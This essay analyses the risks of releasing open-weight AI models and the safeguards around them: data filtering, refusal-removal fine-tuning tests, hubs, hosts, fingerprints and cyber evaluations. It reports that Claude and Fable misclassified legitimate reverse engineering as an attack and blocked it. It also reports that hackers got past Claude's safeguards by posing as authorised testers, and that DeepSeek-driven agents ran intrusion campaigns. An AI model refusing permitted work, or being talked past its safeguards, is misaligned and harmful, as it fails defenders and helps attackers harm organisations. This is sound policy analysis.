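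O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model's help. The argument is fair for their test, where the summary made the answer obvious to a non-expert, but less convincing for a stronger model that can read fifty difficult papers, notice which results fit together and explain them to a beginner. Filtering facts out of that model's training data would not remove its ability to read and explain new material.

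The researchers also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone with the chips and know-how to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. The datasets and tests they borrowed were harmless stand-ins, yet had cost over $200,000 to make. Collecting dangerous material might take rarer expertise. That would delay a small group for some time, but a government weapons programme already employs people with the expertise.

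### Larger models

The models in this experiment were weak by design. They had 6.9 billion weights, had not been trained for conversation and could not compete with the better open models of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights.

Rathi and Radford (2026) report some encouraging results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text, as a safe substitute for dangerous text, from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They tried deleting whole documents and deleting only the medical tokens, which keeps the useful parts of mixed documents. With the medical tokens deleted, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents deleted, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on bigger models.

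The 7,000 figure compares two ways of training a model from scratch. It does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much fine-tuning to restore the missing knowledge. When Rathi and Radford tested hostile fine-tuning, their filtered models were about ten times as robust as models treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

Casper and colleagues point out that larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Nobody knows yet whether this effect outweighs the trend that Rathi and Radford found. Their trend covers only models with up to 1.8 billion weights, so it is weak evidence about models with trillions.

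Models trained on genetic sequences may be harder to protect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, meaning those that can be used for good or harm. An attacker with the same genomes would not have to write a new dataset or pay experts for one, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues rely on would be much smaller.

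### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models for hazardous biological knowledge and reduced several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After both models were trained further not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seemed to have had no substantial effect.

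This result and that of O'Brien and colleagues don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams filtered their data very differently. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. OpenAI kept half of several large datasets, and a model can still learn a good deal of biology from half the documents because they repeat one another. The comparison is therefore better evidence about halving data than about filtering in general. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering can work but depends heavily on how a developer does it, and they complain that developers rarely publish how much they removed. Without those details, customers and regulators can learn very little from a company's statement that it filtered its data.

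Filtering also fails against some kinds of harm, however carefully a developer does it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data cleaned of toxic and harmful text, and those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They argue that a model learns a scientific fact from a small number of documents, but needs no precise knowledge to insult someone or go along with a bad request. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within them.

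Cybersecurity is the most awkward case for filtering. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in programs, whether to fix or exploit them, so a text that teaches one also teaches the other. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive knowledge. I don't expect it to if the developer also wants to sell the model to programmers, because much of what it would have to remove is knowledge of how software works and breaks.

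### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that expects people to tamper with its model can tamper with it first to see how dangerous it becomes. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, conducted a study to do this. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective methods as a stand-in for the attacker's.

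They first produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and was about as capable as before. They then trained it for biology, with specialist questions and a web browser, and separately for cybersecurity, with 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat.

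The altered model scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model tested, usually by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, found in additional tests that it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 when both could use a browser. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level, which helped the company decide to publish.

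The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and without hints none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network. The altered model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, gave up on promising ideas and used its software tools poorly, rather than because it lacked specialist knowledge. Time management, persistence and tool use are general skills that every developer is trying to improve for ordinary customers, so a later open-weight model could be much better at hacking without anyone training it to hack. This is another reason to doubt that filtering can do much about cyberattacks.

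The study is a far better guide to the risk than the published model's refusal rate, but it has limits that no developer could entirely remove. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with the tools of August 2025, and people will be able to combine the same weights with whatever tools exist in 2030. The researchers ran the model with fairly simple software, and they acknowledge that more elaborate setups, such as dividing a task among several copies, have improved results elsewhere. They did not put the filtered documents back into the training data, though doing so might have raised the biology scores further. Their hacking puzzles included no real, previously unknown flaws. A government could also spend far more than the attacker the study assumed and hire specialists to prepare better data.

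OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release. It kept the altered models and the details of its training methods private, which was sensible but makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat. The findings apply only to gpt-oss, so a later and larger model such as Kimi K3 would need its own test.

### Where built-in safeguards buy time

Built-in safeguards are most useful against a small group that wants help with a biological weapon and has no specialist of its own. The necessary knowledge is fairly rare, most customers never need it, and a developer can remove it at modest cost. The group would then have to find the missing material and either fine-tune the model on it or put it in the prompt, and both require some of the expertise the group wanted from the model. This could plausibly delay the group by months, though nobody has measured the delay outside a laboratory. The safeguard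 would stop delaying any such group if a more capable one restored the knowledge and published the modified model.

Safeguards in the weights do very little against harms that require only a model that doesn't refuse. Fraud and harassment take fluent writing, which no developer will remove, so the only protection is refusal training, and someone else has probably already undone it. Altered open-weight image models, for example, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. Cyberattacks take more skill than fraud, but as long as the same skill makes a model good at programming, safeguards in the weights will probably not delay that misuse for long either.

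Even in biology, a filter is a poor replacement for a hosting company's controls. It can't be used to identify who is using the model. It also withholds the knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as from terrorists, whereas O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosting company could filter its model and then let trusted users consult a separate database of the missing material. The third premise is therefore right about most harms but a little too strong about biological weapons. This exception only slightly weakens the argument for moving upstream, because a developer has to filter the data before training the model.

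## Model hubs, hosting companies and data centres that remain in the chain

Most people who use a published model still depend on other companies. They download it from a hub, and if it is too big for their own computer, they either pay an inference host to run it or rent chips and run it themselves. The fourth premise of the argument for moving upstream is that these companies cannot replace the controls the developer has given up.

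Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, points out that policy debates tend to focus on developers and overlook these companies. Its main example is sexual images made without the subject's consent. The developer can screen the training data, a hub can remove models built for the purpose, an application can block requests, and a social network can limit the spread of the images. One company may do several of these jobs for a closed model, but for an open model they fall to separate firms, and each can assume that another will act.

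The three kinds of intermediary see very different things.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse | How a user gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Uploaded files, their descriptions, the accounts that uploaded them and some of the people who download them | A file or an account | Use another hub, a file-sharing network or a renamed copy |
| Inference host | The customer's account, every request and every answer | A model, a customer or a single request | Use another host, rent chips or buy them |
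| Data centre that rents out chips | The customer's account, the number of chips and the hours of use | A customer | Use another data centre or buy chips |

### What hubs remove

A hub can warn an uploader, suspend the account, demand changes to a model, hide it from search results or report the uploader to the authorities. Partnership on AI notes that such penalties depend on people logging in, so they affect those who upload models more than those who download them. Hiding a model still has some value, because many people who would try an altered model if it came up in a search will not go looking for it on a file-sharing network.

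Deciding which files to remove is harder. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who studied Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that a model can both contain objectionable content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can see what is wrong with a photograph by looking at it, but a model file is a long list of numbers, so the moderator has to run it with the right prompts to find out what it does. It is often easier to go by the name and description, which the uploader wrote.

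Casper and colleagues say that Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break its rules because there are so many models to check, they are built in many different ways, and new ones arrive constantly. A thorough check would also involve fine-tuning each model to see how its behaviour changes, which takes far more computing power than running it once.

When one hub bans a model, users who have saved it can upload it to another. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban probably did some good, since anyone looking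 for such a model now had to know where it had gone. But the payment companies had no leverage over the people who had saved the files.

A hub could instead examine models before it lists them. Partnership on AI considers this for models that meet certain criteria, with the hub checking the documentation, the testing and the advice to users. It also cautions that developers often upload many versions in quick succession, and that some build their models in public from the first idea, so there is no finished product to review. A hub that approves each model might also start to look like a publisher responsible for what it carries, instead of a neutral platform. Reviewing only the few most capable models would avoid most of the delay, but it would miss most of the files 404 Media found, which were small add-ons to ordinary image models.

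### Tracing an altered copy

To keep a removed model off its site, a hub has to recognise it when somebody uploads it under another name. The simplest method is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash. This method catches exact copies but misses fine-tuned or compressed versions, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

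Watermarks are meant to survive some alteration, but the word covers two different things. An output watermark is a hidden pattern in the text or pictures a model produces. For text, the usual method uses software outside the weights to influence the model's choice of words, so text from a private copy need not carry the mark. In 2024, Partnership on AI considered it technically infeasible to embed such a watermark in a language model's weights, and found no robust method for watermarking text from open or closed models.

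A model watermark, or fingerprint, identifies the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to build one into the weights. The developer can train the model to respond oddly to a secret prompt, then send that prompt to any model it suspects is a copy. Or it can add a faint pattern of noise across the weights and look for that pattern in a suspect file. The first method works even on a model behind somebody else's API, because the developer only needs to send the prompt, while the second requires the file. With either method, a mark strong enough to survive tampering tends to be easier to notice, and a person who notices it can try to train it away.

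Investigators can also trace a model's origin without a mark. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the new model still resembles the original. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have used this resemblance to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone, and have devised statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a test could confirm the model's origin, or could have revealed it if the city had not disclosed it.

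Fingerprinting a model's weights seems the most promising of the methods for a hub, which has every uploaded file and could check whether new ones derive from banned models. It would not detect distillation, because a model trained on another's answers has its own weights. Knowing a model's origin also does not identify its users. A fingerprint might help the police link a seized laptop to a particular release, but only after they have found the laptop.

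### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Someone who has the file may still need the other intermediaries, depending on its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The weights alone are about 270 gigabytes too big for it.

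Ten chips would hold the weights with only 10 gigabytes to spare, which is too little. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and it needs more when the text is long or many people are using it at once. Raymond's estimate of 12 to 16 chips is consistent with this, since 12 would leave nearly 300 gigabytes free and 16 would make two full servers.

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its weights, stored at roughly 4 bits each, take up about 60 gigabytes. A small company can buy that hardware, and a determined individual might, so an inference host is a convenience for users of gpt-oss-120b. Most users of K3 would struggle to run the model without one.

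Users can run K3 on less hardware. Compressed to 2 bits per weight, it would take up 700 gigabytes and fit on one eight-chip server, although compression that severe usually makes a model worse. A user can also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory or on a disk, but it then answers very slowly. That is impractical for a business with customers waiting, but someone who wants a few dozen answers about one dangerous subject may be happy to leave the machine running overnight.

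Renting the hardware for K3 is easier than buying it. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for each H200, sixteen would cost $48 an hour, or less than $1,200 for a full day. A small group that could not afford to buy the chips could still afford to rent them for a weekend. But it could not easily run K3 at a useful speed without another company knowing that it had rented the chips.

### How long the hardware barrier lasts

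The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability becomes more modest as developers learn to get more out of small models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months before. Such a card costs a few thousand dollars, and millions of people own a similar one.

Mozilla, also using an Epoch AI figure, reported that the best open-weight models of any size lag the best closed ones by about four months. Together, the two estimates imply that a new level of ability reaches people with servers about four months after it first appears, and people with gaming cards after six to twelve months. For the two to eight months in between, anyone who wants that ability from an open-weight model must own expensive hardware or deal with a company that does. By these estimates, a model as good as K3,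 which came out in July 2026, would run on a gaming card by March 2027 at the latest.

That date is somewhat doubtful, because the two estimates come from different years and both rely on benchmarks, which often make small models look better than they prove in use. A 32-gigabyte card can hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits, about one forty-fourth as many as K3 has. A small model can learn to reason well, but it has less room for facts. The barrier may therefore last longer in biology, where obscure knowledge matters a lot, than in programming. Giving a small model web search would make up some of the difference.

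Even if the true gap is two years, it is a delay that starts again with each generation of models, and a rule for hosts would protect against a different set of abilities each time. Such a rule is best suited to dangers that defenders can remove while the gap lasts. A software company can fix a flaw in a few months, whereas knowledge of how to make a pathogen is as dangerous two years later.

### How much use goes through hosts

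Nobody seems to have a good figure for how many people use open-weight models through a host. Partnership on AI wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how much users prefer cloud versions to local ones. The defence and foreign policy site War on the Rocks says that most users of Chinese open-weight models download them and run them on their own computers, but it offers no data.

Download counts on hubs do not measure how much a model is used. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b include those by automated systems that may fetch the same file each time they start, and those by hosts, which need to download a model only once to serve it to a million people. Hosts could count the requests they handle, and Partnership on AI suggests that they publish regular reports on use and violations, but those reports would leave out all use of private copies.

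Hosts could also handle most of the use even if most users run models privately. A single company that runs its customer service on a hosted model could generate more text in a day than thousands of hobbyists running small models on laptops.

People planning crimes have a reason to hide their requests that ordinary businesses lack. Even if 95 per cent of all use went through hosts, the remaining 5 per cent could therefore include most of the people oversight is meant to catch. However, many criminals are careless, and those who need K3 have fewer ways to avoid oversight than those who can manage with gpt-oss-20b.

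### What inference hosts could do

An inference host has most of the controls a developer has over its own hosted model. Partnership on AI says hosts should directly monitor how customers use the models on their machines and enforce terms that forbid harmful use.

Kristian Stout, writing for Truth on the Market, gives an economic argument for putting the burden on firms that provide access to models. They may be the "least-cost avoiders", a legal term for the parties that can prevent a harm most cheaply. These firms see new accounts, payment details, proxy use and patterns in requests long before a regulator could. Stout's main example is an American developer defending its own API against distillation, but the reasoning applies just as well to a company that runs K3 for paying customers.

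Many companies will host Moonshot's K3. Before its release, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that he expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer it. By publishing the weights, Moonshot could make up for its shortage of chips with computing power that other firms had already paid for. Having many hosts extends Moonshot's reach but weakens oversight, because a customer turned away by one host can open an account with another.

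When several companies host the same model, the evidence of misuse is also split among them. Anthropic detected the distillation campaigns against Claude largely because millions of exchanges passed through its systems. Somebody using K3 to look for flaws in the software of hundreds of companies could divide the work among ten hosts, and each would see only a tenth of it. The hosts could share lists of banned customers and suspicious patterns, as banks do with fraud. This would make some of the misuse easier to detect, but a person banned by mistake at one company could then be banned at all the others.

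K3's licence could in principle give Moonshot some oversight of large hosts. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), it requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use that agreement to require logging or filters. Such terms would be easier to enforce against a big cloud company than against a person with a private copy, because the company has a public list of products and a legal department. There is little sign, however, that Moonshot wants to impose them. Sharma describes the clause as part of a business strategy in which a free model brings in paying customers, and a company that relies on other people's servers for its reach has good reason to keep its terms attractive.

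Strict filters would also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to investigate. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. If every inference host had copied Anthropic's filters, Hugging Face would have had to run the open-weight models on its own machines. A large technology company can do this in an emergency, but a hospital under attack probably cannot. A host could exempt security teams from its filters if it vetted them before an emergency.

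### Data centres and private workloads

A customer who rents bare chips and installs K3 on them avoids the inference host. The data centre still has a record of the order, but renting sixteen H200s for a weekend is unremarkable and would look much the same for a start-up testing a product as for a gang writing malware. The records are most useful when investigators already have a suspect and want to know what equipment that person rented.

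A data centre could look more closely at what its customers are doing only by inspecting their data, as Sastry and colleagues noted, and customers with trade secrets or medical records would object strongly. Some customers already prevent such inspection by using confidential computing, which Nvidia supports on its recent data-centre chips. The hardware keeps a customer's data encrypted where the owner of the machine might otherwise read it. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it would hide a criminal's requests equally well. An inference host can use the same hardware to promise its customers that nobody at the company can read what they type.

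Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a computer work on data without ever decrypting it. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. K3 has tens of thousands of times as many, so this technique will not soon prevent its hosts from seeing what users do with it. Confidential computing is the real obstacle to monitoring, and a government that wanted hosts to watch for misuse would have to decide whether to let them sell it. It could perhaps allow the encryption but require an automatic filter inside the protected part of the machine. The filter could block a request without showing it to anyone, so the host would have excludability but almost no visibility.

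### Making hosts liable for Chinese models

The American government has considered using hosts, though mainly out of concern about Chinese models. In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) attributes this to a single source close to the administration. The same source said that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Two security offices had also considered an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models, according to the source. By September 2026 the administration was reportedly weighing an order on host liability again, according to Sharma.

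Such an order would reach the large hosts, which have addresses, assets and lawyers, but they couldn't be certain that the guarantee was true. The developer, or anyone who has altered the model since, could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal. Casper and colleagues note that models which pass through many hands are more exposed to this. A host can test for backdoors but can't prove that there are none. A careful company might therefore refuse to host any Chinese model, in which case the order would work as a ban.

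It would also do little about misuse. A host that worries about paying for a security breach will inspect the model and isolate it from customers' data, but it has no new reason to check whether a customer is using the model to plan an attack on someone else. To replace the oversight that publication removes, a rule would have to require hosts to identify the customers of highly capable models and look for dangerous use, whichever country the model came from. Hosts could do this, although they could not guarantee that a model is safe.

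Under the framework that the White House settled on in August 2026, companies can volunteer closed models for government review before release, and the text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the dispute over the use of Chinese models was a separate negotiation about access and government purchasing.

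### Which chokepoints the law can reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after the developer has lost control, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Stout is much more hostile to export controls, which he thinks have mostly failed at high cost. Yet his account of the law also supports acting against companies rather than files.

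An Entity List designation restricts what Americans may export to a laboratory, but does not stop anyone in the United States from downloading a model the laboratory has made public. For published weights, Stout's narrower description of a designation in Truth on the Market is therefore more convincing than that of Axios, which describes it as effectively cutting off American access to the laboratory. Freely published software also generally falls outside the export regulations. If the president tried to ban a free model file under his emergency economic powers, he would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

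Stout thinks that restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court. One precedent is the action against Kaspersky, the Russian security software company. Sharma also doubts that a download ban would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The government can do that because it is the customer. It is not the customer when a private company chooses DeepSeek for its low prices, but it could still regulate the American host that runs the model for that company.

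### Foreign hosts

An American rule would not bind a host in Shanghai or, in most cases, one in Singapore. War on the Rocks warns that each compliance requirement may push developers towards less regulated alternatives, possibly including Chinese hosts that do no screening. The risk is greatest if the rule inconveniences honest customers. For example, a programmer might accept a one-time identity check but leave a host that refuses every fifth request.

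Chinese companies would welcome the business. According to Sharma, Alibaba gives away Qwen partly to draw customers to Alibaba Cloud. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt. If a customer moves to one of these services, the provider still holds logs of the customer's activity, but it answers to Chinese law, and American or European investigators may never see those logs.

Chinese export controls may soon send more customers that way. In the autumn of 2026 China's government proposed controls on advanced AI, with public consultation until 15 November. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists criteria that include training that takes 10^26 operations, a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards, or two trillion or more weights. K3 has more than two trillion. The Commerce Ministry said that access to certain AI services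 through APIs, websites and apps would not be restricted. If the rules take effect in that form, foreigners might be able to use a successor to K3 only on Chinese servers. The developer would then keep all three powers over it, and American hosts would not have the weights to run it.

For models already published, the case for using intermediaries is strongest where the hardware is expensive and there are few hosts. K3 requires expensive hardware today and may for another year. During that time, requiring large hosts to know their customers would deter careless users and give investigators records to follow, but it would not stop a group prepared to rent chips abroad. It would do almost nothing about gpt-oss-120b, because users can run the whole model on one chip in their own office. The fourth premise is therefore nearly true for small models but premature for the largest ones.

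## How much risk publication adds

Losing oversight of a model matters only if people do more harm with it than they would have done with existing models and tools. Researchers call the additional risk from a release "marginal risk". The fifth premise in the argument for moving upstream is that this risk is large. If a published model repeats facts about a virus that are already on Wikipedia, repeating them adds almost no marginal risk, however alarming the facts are.

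### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate marginal risk, which they adapted from the way security specialists analyse threats to computer systems. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.) It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The researcher names the misuse, explains how someone would carry it out and says who that person is, because a lone hacker and a government have very different resources.
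2. Estimate the existing risk, which is how much harm of this kind people do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the new risk. Defenders will adapt, and may use AI to do it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve.

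The fourth step needs a baseline, which can be the world as it is or a release of the same model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues point out that using the API baseline requires researchers to check how well the API's safeguards work, instead of assuming that a closed model is safe.

### Phishing emails and fake sexual images

The method gives very different results for different harms. A phishing email tricks someone into handing over a password or money. Criminals sent huge numbers of them long before language models existed, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the filters in email services and operating systems can catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. Much of what a filter checks, such as the sender's address and where the links lead, doesn't depend on how the email is worded.

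A language model can improve a scam email's prose, translate it and tailor it to each victim, so the model adds some risk. But publishing its weights adds little risk beyond hosting it, because a request for a polite email from an accounts department looks innocent and a hosted model would probably fulfil it. The weakest assumption here is that email filters will keep up when every victim receives a different message.

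Open image models have increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people by making them much easier to produce. People were already making them with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Now, once one person has fine-tuned an open model to depict a particular woman, others can use it without any skill, and many image models run on a laptop or a phone. A company that hosts an image model can block requests for such images, but anyone with a downloaded copy can remove the block.

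Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk to be considerable and the defences weak. Websites can take down the images and the models tailored to make them, but nobody can recall the general-purpose models they are built on, and the images also spread through anonymous or encrypted channels. The volume of generated sexual images of children could also overwhelm the police.

A spam filter can block a phishing email before it reaches its victim, but nothing comparable protects the subject of a fake image. A host can also recognise a request for a sexual image far more easily than a request for a dishonest email. The difference between these cases has little to do with how capable the model is.

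### The argument over the most capable models

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because the harm from the worst misuse could outweigh the benefits. Their argument is stronger because a developer who holds a model back can still publish it later, while publication cannot be undone.

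Kapoor and colleagues replied that the evidence was thin. They checked seven studies of misuse, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, against their six steps. They found six of the studies incomplete, though they noted that this did not necessarily make them wrong. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk, while those of voice-cloning scams and sexual images offered at least some. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two experiments from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for biological weapons, compared with the internet alone.

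The two sides were partly arguing about different models. Seger and colleagues worried about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues asked for evidence about existing ones. An experiment in which a 2023 model fails to help a terrorist is weak evidence about the risk from a model released three years later. But if a hypothetical danger were enough to justify a restriction, a government could restrict almost anything. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of, and that it cannot settle whether to release a model because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

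In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, took on the task and received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at the time nor ruled them out for the future.

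NTIA recommended monitoring instead. It called for audits and disclosures from developers, compulsory if appropriate, and research into what the models could do and how people used them. It wanted the government to measure how long a new ability in closed models takes to reach open ones. It also asked for indicators and thresholds to help officials decide when to act, possibly by restricting access to a model.

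NTIA also identified the plan's main weakness, which is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released models with the dangerous abilities. Officials could then restrict the next model, but the one that prompted the restriction would already be on people's computers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA asked for estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, and several now exist. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months in general ability. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

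If these figures are right, a government that tests closed models gets four to seven months' warning before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone with enough hardware.

A short lag between hosted and open models also limits how much risk publication can add compared with hosting. By the time an open model matches a hosted one, anyone able to get past the host's checks has had access to the same capabilities for months.

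These are averages, however, and a lag in months does not measure the gap in ability. When models improve quickly, four months can separate a model that rarely completes a task from one that completes it most of the time.

### Testing Kimi K3

Four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

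One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and has it try to write code that exploits the flaw. K3 scored 32 per cent across 41 flaws. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June, scored 24 per cent. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

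The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, was built with a route through it, and did not penalize K3 for setting off alarms. The evaluators also gave K3 its initial access, and could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network.

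The scores understate K3's marginal risk in one respect. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. K3 may therefore be more useful than the stronger American models to someone who can't get round Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters.

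Hosting alone would not have solved this problem. K3 was still hosted when the assessment came out, yet it attempted the attacks. Moonshot could have added stronger filters at that point.

### Attackers who use DeepSeek

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. They rated the marginal risk of that misuse as low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Much more evidence of attackers using open models has emerged since then.

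CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which a hacking group linked to China combined DeepSeek and another commercial language model with ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents to look for ways into computer systems. The group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Over 11 days, one ARTEX controller directed attacks on targets in at least 14 countries.

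A human operator gave the instructions, but the agents worked far faster than a person could. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive as saying that a hacker typing by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. CrowdStrike estimated that the group had broken into about 140 of its targets, including some cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did inside only nine organisations.

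Whether hosting would have prevented these attacks depends partly on where the group ran DeepSeek, which National Law Review does not say. If the group used DeepSeek's own API, DeepSeek was already hosting the model and either missed the attacks or let them happen. If it ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have seen them. The agents that planned a single intrusion took in about 1.4 billion tokens, so a host looking for such activity would have had plenty of evidence. If blocked, the group might have moved to another host or opened hundreds of accounts, as the proxy services that resell Claude do.

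Other hackers have carried out attacks using a model that was available only through hosted access. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about four groups that carried out attacks between May and August, mostly with versions of Claude and partly with DeepSeek. They often got past the safeguards by persuading the model that they were doing authorised security testing. One group broke into at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina. CrowdStrike could tell which models the groups used because all four had left their systems open on the web, so more careful attackers may well use different models.

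The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 offers better evidence of what publication adds, because it looked at why hackers prefer one model to another. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Chinese hackers would like to use Western models, but getting past their guardrails takes much more effort. DeepSeek is cheap to run and easy to customise, and its guardrails are weak. By August, TeamT5 had not recorded any attacks using Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

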